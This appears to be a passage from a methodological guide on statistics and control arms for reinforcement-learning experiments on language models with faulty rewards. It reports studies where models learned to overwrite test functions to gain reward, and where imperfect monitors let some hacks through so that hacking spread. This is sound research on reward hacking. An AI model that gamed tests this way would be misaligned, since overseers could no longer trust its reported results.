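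Each condition had three models, trained for 200 steps each. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. With the loophole open, every run learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models hacked in about 79% of their answers to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but overwrote the test anyway. The evaluation used ten other names for the testing function, so the models had not simply memorised one name. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of their answers.

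The researchers then tried to prevent the hacking with monitors that flag suspicious rollouts. A penalty subtracted 3 points from each flagged rollout, while screening excluded flagged rollouts from the update. The monitors included a perfect check against the true tests, versions of that check with artificial mistakes, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and a language-model judge.

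Most of these runs had one of two outcomes. Either the model hardly hacked at all, or its hacking rate reached 40% to 60%.

The penalty with a 90% accurate monitor shows how chance can decide between them. Nine hacks in ten lost the 3 points and kept only 0.5 for formatting, while the tenth earned 3.5. The average hack therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 that most wrong answers earned. Hacking paid on average in all three runs, but only one of them learned it. In that run, a few hacks escaped the monitor at around step 50, and the updates made hacking more common. By about step 100 it made up a fifth of the rollouts, enough for the policy to benefit from it steadily. In the other two runs, hacking may have been too rare for this to start.

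The average hacking rate in this condition was 15%, but only one of the three runs learned to hack. If the other two stayed near zero, its rate must have been about 45%, so no run was close to the average. The standard deviation would be 26 points, and the usual summary of 15% ± 26 would include negative rates. It would be clearer to report how many runs learned to hack, give the rate for the one that did, and plot each run separately.

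A run that has not hacked by step 200 may still hack later. *SimHack* found that hacking starts at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe, so the number of runs counted as hacking depends on when training stops. Papers should therefore report the onset times along with the count.

Robust averages make the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021), an influential guide to reporting results from a few runs, recommends interval estimates and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. That works well for comparing typical performance across many tasks. But if one run of four learns to hack and the other three don't, the interquartile mean of the hacking rate is zero, because it drops the only run that hacked.

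### What the paired t-test compares

The researchers tested their results with a paired t-test. For each of the 113 test problems, they averaged 30 scores, ten answers from each of the three trained models, and compared that average with the one for the models trained without the loophole. The test therefore had 113 pairs, one per problem.

This treats the problems as the random sample and the three models as fixed. Suppose one of the three models hacks in 45% of its answers, equally often on every problem, and the other two never hack. The hacking rate on each problem, averaged over the three models, is then about 15%, with a standard deviation across problems of about 5 points from sampling. Dividing by √113 gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, so against a baseline of zero the t statistic is about 30. Even if the hacking model always hacked on some problems and never on others,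 t would be nearly 10. In both cases the p-value would be tiny, although two of the three runs showed no effect.

The test can show that these three models, taken together, would also hack more than the baseline models on other problems of the same kind, but not that three new runs would do the same, because it ignores the variation between runs. To support a claim about the training method, the experimenters should calculate one score per run and then compare the runs. A mixed model, which estimates the variation between runs and between problems together, can support both kinds of claim, but three runs are too few for it to estimate the variation between runs well.

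The distinction affects one of the study's most surprising results. Models trained with the loophole and a perfect monitor solved more problems than models trained without the loophole (p < 0.01). The researchers suggest that the baseline models may have learned a hidden behavior related to hacking. That is possible, but three runs that did well by chance could produce the same p-value.

Comparisons between monitors are even weaker. With penalties, no run hacked under the activity-based classifier, which was about 80% accurate, and one of three runs hacked under the 90% accurate monitor. A difference of one run would be unsurprising even if the two were equally effective, so it is weak support for the researchers' claim that the classifier outperformed the more accurate monitor. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in 4 of 15 screening runs and 1 of 15 penalty runs. Fisher's exact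 test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the hacked runs at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.33.

The researchers report the number of hacked runs in every condition and warn that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. But they ran their alternative loopholes and prompts only once each. A more detailed prompt gave a hacking rate of about 21%, but it's impossible to tell from one run whether the wording or the seed lowered the rate.

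### Counting hacked runs

If all three runs of an arm learn to hack, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that would do so is 29% to 100%. The lower limit is the cube root of 0.025, because if only 29% of runs hacked, three in a row would still do so 2.5% of the time. With ten runs, all hacking, the lower limit would rise to 69%. Raising it to 90% would take about 35 runs, again all hacking.

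With three runs per arm, a result is not significant at the usual 5% level even if all three runs in one arm hack and none in the clean arm do. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two arms of three, and two of these put all the runs that hacked in the same arm, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs per arm there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.029.

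An experiment with enough seeds to reach significance may still be unlikely to do so. The last column below shows how likely it is if the faulty reward leads to hacking in 80% of runs and the control reward in 20%.

| Runs per arm | Smallest possible p | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 64% |

An experiment with ten runs per arm would fail to detect even a difference of 60 percentage points about a third of the time. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs or a more sensitive measure, such as the onset step. Experimenters should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

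There is good reason to believe that the loophole caused the hacking in the overwritten-tests experiment, even though the count alone, with a p-value of 0.10, can't establish it. Before training, the model almost never overwrote the function, and the reward gave it nothing to gain by doing so without the loophole. A claim that one monitor prevents hacking better than another has no such support, so it depends much more on the number of runs.

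Experiments with few seeds can easily miss rare outcomes. In one of Mao and colleagues' groups of 16 runs with random rewards, one run gained 66.5 points and the other fifteen hardly changed. If each run has a 1-in-16 chance of such a gain, an experiment with three seeds has an 82% chance of missing it. The best run's score also tends to rise with the number of seeds. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" by its expected score over training randomness, but several of their headline comparisons use the best run, so those results depend partly on how many seeds were run.

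### Small differences between averages

When outcomes vary smoothly, averages are useful again, but we need to know how many runs to average. Researchers faced this problem before language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the average curves differed so much that they seemed to come from two algorithms.

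Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's *How Many Random Seeds?*, from the same year, showed how to plan for this. For two arms with the same standard deviation σ between seeds, the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference Δ is roughly

n = 2·((1.96 + 0.84)·σ/Δ)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose the clean score has a standard deviation of 0.013 between seeds and we want to detect a loss of 0.01. Then n = 2·(2.80 × 1.3)² = 26.5, so each arm needs about 27 seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same formula gives 16 seeds per arm for a difference of 0.05, 44 for 0.03 and 98 for 0.02. Halving the difference quadruples the cost.

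The formula needs a value for σ, which a small pilot estimates imprecisely. For the three Greek fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 3 seeds and about 400. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three runs is below the true value 63% of the time, so most three-run pilots lead to experiments that are too small.

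*CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks, measured how much confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added. Averaged over tasks, they narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and more slowly after that. At ten seeds, the interval was around 5% on some tasks but still about 30% on others. With three seeds, the confidence bands of the different methods overlapped for most of training.

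### Seed spreads in papers from 2026

Several recent papers on language and robot models repeat their main comparison with a few seeds. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), Cao, Wen and Chen compared standard GRPO with a version that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. The method in *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on a selection of rollouts that favours short correct answers. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared two designs for robot-control models. None of these papers studies reward errors, but they show how large a difference must be to stand out.

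| Comparison | Seeds per arm | Standard deviations between seeds | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: score on competition problems (points) | 3 | 2.2 and 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model: accuracy (points) | 3 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model: answer length (tokens) | 3 | 830 and 1,076 | 2,503 |
| *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*: success rate (points) | 5 | 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.1 |

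In three of the four rows, the difference is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. For Cao and colleagues' new method, the best and worst seeds are 4.1 points apart, more than twice the average gain. Their main results come from seed 42, which gave the largest gain of the three, 2.9 points against an average of 1.8. One of the three seeds had to give the largest gain, so this doesn't suggest that they chose seed 42 for its result, but the average is the fairer estimate.

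The same runs can be noisy on one measure and stable on another. Chen and colleagues' three seeds provide almost no evidence about which method is more accurate, but good evidence that the new one gives shorter answers. In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned in Greek, in traces of 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line varied from 3% to 41%. Experimenters should therefore estimate the spread separately for the clean score, the trigger rate and any other measure they plan to report.

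Three seeds are enough to show some large effects. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models on visual Sudoku puzzles, reached total accuracies of 57.9%, 58.1% and 58.6% on three seeds. On one group of puzzles, its scores differed by 1.2 points across seeds, and it beat a rival method by 17.6 points. The rival was run only once, but its score would have to vary far more than AdaC-GRPO's did to close that gap.

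Li Chen and colleagues also repeated only their best configuration. They say that on every benchmark they report, the spread between its seeds is smaller than its gap to every configuration that skipped reinforcement learning or began it later. This is true on two harder benchmarks but not on the test set that resembles the training data, where the model scored 76.5% both before and after reinforcement learning and the spread between seeds was 0.9 points.

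### Pairing seeds across arms

Experimenters can give run 1 of every arm the same seed, run 2 another shared seed, and so on. They then subtract the scores within each pair before averaging. If a seed produces an unhelpful prompt order or poor starting values for the LoRA matrices, it should lower both scores, and the subtraction removes the shared part. With correlation ρ between paired scores, the standard deviation of the differences is

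σ_d = σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

and the number of pairs needed is (1 − ρ) times the earlier figure. In the example that needed 27 seeds per arm, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to 14 pairs. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 3, but the formula is too optimistic for so few runs, and the experiment would really need about 5.

In reinforcement learning, paired runs keep the same prompt order and starting values, but their rollouts soon diverge once an update has made the two policies slightly different. Suppose one policy gives a word a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49. A random draw of 0.50 then selects that word for one policy and a different word for the other. All the text that follows can differ, and so can the next update.

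How much the pairing saves is therefore something to measure. The robot comparison is a favourable case.

| Comparison | Pairs | Mean gain | 95% interval without pairing | 95% interval with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* | 5 | 1.1 | −0.9 to 3.1 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Cao and colleagues | 3 | 1.8 | −2.2 to 5.8 | −1.0 to 4.6 |

The robot models' scores had a correlation of about 0.98 across seeds, and one design won in all five pairs, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Models of this kind usually learn from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, so both designs can see the same data throughout training if they share a seed. Cao and colleagues' scores also correlated strongly, at 0.93, but three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation well. Their gains were all positive, at 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, but the paired interval still includes zero.

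Cao and colleagues also ran a test across problems. With seed 42, the new method gave more correct answers on 29 of the 90 problems and fewer on 15 (p = 0.049). Like the t-test in the overwritten-tests experiment, this test compares two particular trained models, so the three paired seeds are better evidence about the method.

A consistent direction across a few seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. If the arms were really equal, three differences would all have the same sign a quarter of the time, and it takes six pairs to bring that below 5%. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), Fu, Lin and colleagues report gains of 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points over GRPO on three paired seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model. A paired t-test gives p = 0.005 because the gains are so similar, but the test assumes that such differences follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check this.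 Fu and colleagues reasonably say that their seeds support repeatability, and they make no strong claim of significance.

Sharing seeds between arms has no drawback, but analysing the runs as pairs reduces statistical power when the correlation is low. With three runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the estimated difference in a paired analysis, compared with 2.78 in an unpaired one. Experimenters should therefore choose the analysis before they see the results.

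Mao and colleagues eliminated drift within their pairs by training both checkpoints on stored rollouts with stored rewards, from the same starting LoRA values. This method would suit few experiments on reward errors, though, because a policy that trains only on stored text cannot sample an exploit, earn the reward and then sample the exploit more often.

### Showing that an error does no harm

Experimenters sometimes want to show that an error makes no difference. A confidence interval that includes zero is not enough, as Plesner and colleagues' flip experiment illustrated. For an equivalence test, experimenters choose a margin m before training, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a difference of +m or more, and separately a difference of −m or less. Each test uses the 5% level, so both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence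 interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

Chen and colleagues claim that their method preserves accuracy. To support this, they need only show that it does no harm, which calls for a one-sided test, known as a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 1 point, their 7-billion-parameter model passes. Its difference from GRPO is 0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 1.1, which rules out a loss of 1 point. The 3-billion-parameter model also passes, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.5. The 7-billion-parameter result would narrowly fail a two-sided equivalence test with the same margin, because its interval includes gains of up to 1.1 points. These results would be more convincing if the researchers had set the margin in advance, since both models would fail the non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.25 points.

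Equivalence tests need about as many runs as ordinary ones. If the arms are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it requires roughly

n = 2·((1.64 + 1.28)·σ/m)²

seeds per arm. For a standard deviation of 0.013 and a margin of 0.01, that is about 29. Three seeds would be enough only if the margin were at least two or three times the standard deviation, and for many clean scores such a margin would allow a serious loss.

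Two arms can have almost the same average even if one of them occasionally collapses. If one run in 20 loses 15 points, the average falls by only 0.75, which is within a 1-point margin. Claims that an error is safe therefore also need a limit on the share of bad runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure, and ruling out 5% or more takes 59. Three clean runs rule out only rates above 63%, so the classifier that prevented hacking in all three penalty runs might still fail half the time.

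## Attributing a change in behaviour to the reward

A biased arm can differ from a control for reasons other than the reward error. To attribute a change in behaviour to that error, experimenters must first define the effect they want to measure, then choose control arms that rule out the other explanations.

For a measured behaviour Y, such as the trigger rate, the effect of an injected error is

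effect = E[Y | do(biased reward)] − E[Y | do(clean reward)]

where E is the average over training seeds and "do" means that somebody set the reward instead of merely observing it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with farmers who tended to use pesticides on the best parts of their land. Comparing treated with untreated plots would mix the effect of the pesticide with that of the soil. Comparing commercial models whose judges do and don't reward flattery has the same flaw, because the models differ in many other ways.

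Random assignment solves this problem for plots of land. An easier solution in training experiments is to start both arms from identical copies of one model. Random assignment is then useful mainly for conditions that the experimenter can't copy exactly, such as which machine a run uses.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Suppose self-praise rises from 5% to 40% of responses under the biased reward, and from 5% to 25% under the clean one. Clean training added 20 points, perhaps because the judge already scores confident answers higher. The error in the biased reward therefore accounts for only 15 points of the 35-point rise.

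Comparing a model before and after training can also understate an effect. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the untrained model wrote 192 tokens per answer, models trained with a strong penalty on length wrote 170, and models given the same training without the penalty wrote 204. The penalty therefore shortened answers by 34 tokens, but the before-and-after comparison shows a reduction of only 22.

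The choice of baseline can even change the apparent direction of an effect. When a user questioned its correct answers, the untrained model abandoned 65% of them, compared with 60% for the model trained with the strong penalty and 58% for the model trained with no penalty. The penalty seems to help compared with the untrained model, but to do slight harm compared with the model trained without it, which is the right control. The gap between the two trained models is well within the noise, so the safest conclusion is that the experiment found no effect of the penalty.

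### What each control arm rules out

Here is the self-praise example again, with invented results for three more arms:

| Arm | Self-praise after training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biased reward | 40% | – |
| Untrained model | 5% | The model already behaved this way |
| Clean reward | 25% | Ordinary training on this judge produces the behaviour |
| Random reward | 7% | Any updates to this model produce it |
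| Clean reward plus shuffled bonus | 24% | A noisier reward produces it |
| Clean reward plus a bonus for a harmless feature | 26% | Any learnable bonus produces it |

The effect is defined as the difference between the biased arm and the clean arm. The last three arms help explain that difference. If the shuffled bonus had also raised self-praise to 40%, the error would still have caused the rise, but by adding noise rather than by rewarding self-praise.

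The harmless bonus is most useful for studying off-target behaviour. Suppose the policy in the self-praise arm also gives worse medical advice. This might happen whenever a policy has something else to learn, so the experimenters could train another arm with an equal bonus for a neutral closing phrase. If its advice gets equally bad, the decline is not specific to self-praise. Before training, the phrase should appear about as often as self-praise, and it should be easy to add without changing the rest of the answer. Experimenters also need to check that the bonus is harmless in training, because even a bonus for "Certainly" did real damage in the decimal-sum experiments.

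### Random rewards as a control

A random-reward arm reveals changes that this kind of training would bring out of the model whatever it rewarded, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how to plan such an arm. After supervised fine-tuning, its Qwen model reasoned in Greek but often left out the requested answer line, sometimes put the answer in its reasoning, and frequently ignored an instruction to reason in English. The researchers tried to repair these defects with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. They decided before training which results would count as success, and they had a rule to withdraw any result that the random arm matched.

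| Reward | Answer line missing (%) | Answer in reasoning (%) | Obeyed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.1 | 3.53 | 44.8 |
| Random | 22.1 | 3.61 | 44.1 |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 2.5 | 0.00 | 48.8 |
| The same, plus matching the language | 5.6 | 0.04 | 45.9 |
| The same, plus obeying the instruction | 2.8 | 0.02 | 53.9 |

The researchers kept their results because the random-reward arm hardly changed. The share of missing answer lines fell by 21.6 points in the third row, but by only 2.0 points under random rewards. Each arm had a single seed, but all three arms with a format reward ended far below the random arm, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

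Obedience rose by 9.1 points from its starting level, or 9.8 points relative to the random arm. The researchers had required a rise of at least 15 points before calling obedience trainable, so they reported only that it responded to the reward. The random arm differs in every reward term, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the obedience term. Compared with the arm that lacks only this term, the gain is 8.0 points. That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect either, because the language term already rewarded reasoning in the instructed language.

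A pilot for this study showed that an arm can miss its treatment without triggering an error. The software failed to pass the instruction to the reward function, which scored the obedience term as zero, so that arm was in effect a copy of another. The researchers then added a check that the instructions reach the reward function.

Mao and colleagues proved that a random reward carries no information about which responses are correct if each reward is drawn independently of the prompt, the response and the history of the run. Two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys would produce the same responses, rewards and updates at every step, because the key is never used in training. The same argument applies to a trigger such as self-praise, so if self-praise spreads under random rewards, it is not because the reward favoured it.

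This guarantee is easy to break by accident. Picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy breaks it by using the answer key, and giving unfinished responses a reward of zero breaks it by making the reward depend on the response.

A reward that carries no information can still change a model. Mao and colleagues use random rewards to probe how much a starting model can improve with further training. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems at the start, but their best runs under correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. An early checkpoint gained about half a point under either correct or random rewards. A later checkpoint had the largest average gain from random rewards, and most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

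A random-reward arm therefore measures how one starting model reacts to uninformative updates, and isn't a neutral baseline. That reaction can vary greatly between seeds, so the single random-reward run in the Greek study is weaker evidence than it appears from its flat scores.

### Shuffling the bonus

In the shuffled-bonus arm, the experimenters calculate the bonuses for each group as usual, then hand them out at random among its responses. If k of the G responses contain the trigger, every response has the same expected bonus:

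α·k/G

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so on average the bonus favours no response. It still adds noise to the reward.

A shuffle should sometimes return a bonus to the response that earned it. When one response in a group of four contains the trigger, this happens a quarter of the time. If the experimenters prevented it, that response would never get the bonus, and training would discourage the trigger.

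Shuffling keeps the size and number of the bonuses, but it may change the variance of the total reward. If the trigger is more common in poor answers, the real bonus partly cancels their low scores. For example, if four answers have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the worst gets a bonus of 0.5, the total rewards have a variance of 0.017. With the bonus shuffled, the variance averages 0.067, about four times as much, so this control adds more noise than the real bonus.

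*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) handles a related problem in supervised fine-tuning. Its default control shuffles the training labels but keeps the prompts, data order and number of updates. A stricter control also matches prompt difficulty and uses labels that match the originals on exactly half of the prompts. In a bonus experiment, the equivalent would be to shuffle the bonus only among responses with similar clean scores, though small groups may contain few such responses.

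The amount of noise also comes to differ between the two arms during training. The trigger becomes more common in the biased arm but should not in the shuffled one, so the shuffled arm gets fewer bonuses. A yoked control avoids this by copying its rewards from another run. The idea comes from experiments in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did.

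Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, which played a game that involved choosing A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. In the first eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins did so in 634.

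Schulz then tested how quickly the copies learned a new task. In a repeat with eight other starting checkpoints, the copies in control gained 3.24 points more than the yoked copies. To find out whether control had helped or its absence had harmed, Schulz added reference copies that had no reward training. The yoked copies did about as well as these (0.56 points better, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 1.50), so the gap was mostly a benefit of control. A shuffled-bonus arm needs a clean arm beside it for the same reason.

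Yoking did not make everything else equal. Each copy received a small penalty for starting with B, and the yoked copies learned to avoid it. They chose A twice in 2,369 games, compared with 23 times for their twins. Similarly, in a bonus experiment, a policy with shuffled bonuses would still learn from the clean score.

### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues studied a reward change that developers make on purpose. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may subtract a penalty for length. The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on

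r = r_model − λ·(tokens/100)

where r_model is the score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four seeds at each level. They then gave the twelve trained policies and the untrained model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For the open questions, each model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
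|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-question accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but it made the policies overconfident and much worse at open-ended questions.

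The zero-penalty arm shows that the penalty caused the damage. Policies in that arm were trained with the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the others, but their accuracy and confidence stayed close to the untrained model's. Without that arm, ordinary training on this reward model could have explained the damage.

Overconfidence increased mainly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounted for the other 4.

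The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for open-question accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of only about 3 points, so most of the interval's width must come from differences between the four seeds. At λ = 4, the accuracy loss is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty redirected training from length to confident wording, which the reward model also favours. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. All five reward models it tested, including the one in this experiment, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Expressing doubt also takes words, so a length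 penalty discourages it directly.

The penalty clearly caused the damage, but the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, so a large penalty also reduces the influence of the reward model's score. Weaker or noisier guidance might have reduced accuracy by itself. An arm with the same penalties shuffled within each group would test this. If its accuracy stayed near 56%, noise alone could not explain the loss.

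### Removed, relocated or overcorrected

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of an attempt to remove a bias by whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
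| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further category covers repairs whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate the bias, such as human or machine judgements.

They classify their length penalty as harmful substitution because confidence rose and open-question accuracy fell. If they measured true quality by multiple-choice accuracy instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

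Developers usually check a repaired reward on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. They might test whether the reward still correlates with response length. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on an audit set can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. Their proof combines one repaired reward with four starting models.

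Each response has a length y₁, another unwanted feature y₂ and a true quality y₃. The faulty reward is y₁ + y₂ + y₃. On the audit set the three features are uncorrelated, so the repair subtracts y₁ and leaves y₂ + y₃. The audit set, the rewards and the repair are the same for all four starting models, and so is every audit score.

In the starting models' own responses, each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and length may correlate with the other two. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R/β). For normally distributed features, this moves each feature's mean by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features (including itself), divided by β. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the trained policy's averages by

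change in y₂ = −ρ₁₂/β

change in quality = −ρ₁₃/β

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation of length with the other unwanted feature and ρ₁₃ is its correlation with quality. With β = 1, the four starting models give:

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in y₂ | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
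| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The two middle rows are labelled as substitution even though the other unwanted feature falls, because the taxonomy counts any change in that feature as substitution. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since a ρ₁₂ of −0.5 would make the feature rise without altering the changes in quality.

The proof shows that audit scores can mislead, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of policies trained on them with PPO. The proof also requires an audit set that differs from the starting model's own responses. If the audit responses come from that model and β is known, researchers can reweight them by exp(R/β) to predict the result of training. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting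 model rarely writes.

A better check is to train policies with and without the repair, then measure quality and the other unwanted features in their responses. According to a second theorem, these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. The theorem is almost true by definition, because the same measurements define the categories, and it covers only the features on the researchers' list. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all the necessary measurements.

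*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by retraining it on about 30,000 existing preference pairs and about 15,000 new ones that targeted behaviours the policy had exploited. The repair failed when the new reward model was used in training. The policy's scores on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. This pattern doesn't show whether the policy found new exploits or the retraining had only partly removed the old ones.

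### Total and direct effects

The effect defined at the start of this section is a total effect, which includes every route from the reward to the behaviour. Suppose a bonus for lists makes answers 100 words longer. The extra length lowers accuracy by 3 points, while the lists themselves raise it by 1 point. The total effect on accuracy is then −2 points, although the direct effect, with length held fixed, is +1 point.

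Comparing only answers of similar length can give a misleading estimate of the direct effect, because length also depends on other things, such as the difficulty of the question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and both policies solve 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The clean policy writes short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. The biased policy does the same, except that it writes long answers to half of the easy questions.

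| Answers compared | Clean policy correct | Biased policy correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 70% |
| Short | 90% | 90% |
| Long | 50% | 63% |

Among long answers, the biased policy looks 13 points more accurate, although the bonus has no effect on accuracy. The difference arises because more of its long answers are to easy questions.

The Greek study found a similar pattern in real data. Its base model was right 82.5% of the time when it reasoned for fewer than 400 words and 72.3% when it reasoned for longer. The researchers concluded that long reasoning was a sign that the model was struggling with the question, and they made no causal claim about length.

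To hold a factor fixed, experimenters have to set it themselves. The same researchers found that their model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English questions were an easier mix, so the gap didn't show that the model reasoned worse in Greek. When they kept the questions and the answer language the same and changed only the language of reasoning, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, which is within the noise.

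The copies that controlled their rewards had also practised different answers from their twins, and this practice alone might have helped them. To test this, Schulz trained further copies to imitate those answers without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies that had earned the rewards. Practice could therefore account for most of the benefit, although imitation is a different kind of training and the ratio of the two gains is only a rough guide.

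In a second experiment, both copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the same answer sequence, while the other's came at random. The first copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. This difference cannot be due to practising different answers, because both copies trained on the same ones. The figure is not comparable with the earlier gains because the second experiment used a different test.

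To control for answer length, experimenters could give both trained policies the same word limit during testing, though a limit far from a policy's usual length may itself cause errors. In the length-penalty experiment, the open questions required only a short answer and a probability, so shorter test answers are unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy.

I think the total effect should usually be the main result, because users receive whatever the trained policy writes. The direct effect is useful when a developer wants to know whether controlling length would fix the problem.

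### Graded responses and reversals

If the behaviour grows with the intensity of the error, we can rule out causes that are equally present at every non-zero level, such as a software fault in all the biased arms. But a trend across only three levels is weak evidence by itself, because the three averages would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if intensity had no effect. With five levels, that chance drops to 1 in 120.

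In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models solved problems honestly for a period before they returned to hacking, and the researchers suspected that they returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, the researchers capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Lower caps brought hacking back sooner in both models. This supports the explanation, but a lower cap also leaves fewer rollouts in each update and makes hacks a larger share of them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of less reward for honest solutions from the effects of these other changes.

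When a repair lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a similar sweep, in which developers remove different fractions of the estimated bias. If any partial correction improves quality, the full correction removed too much, and if none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

In a reversal test, researchers remove the error from the reward partway through training and check whether the behaviour disappears. Beigi and colleagues copied a model at about step 180, when 40% of its programs were hacks, and continued training the copies under different rewards. Hacking kept rising under the original faulty reward, but under the correct reward it fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The faulty reward was therefore sustaining the hacking at that point, though this result does not show that it caused the first hacks. Hacking also fell to between 4% and 7%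 under random rewards, so the decline did not depend on rewarding correct programs.

Training with correct rewards for 80 steps did not return the model to its original state. When Beigi and colleagues then restored the faulty reward, hacking passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with about 164 steps the first time.

A behaviour that persists after the error is removed may still have come from the error. If the clean judge's scores don't depend on self-praise, training without the bonus doesn't discourage it, unless a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

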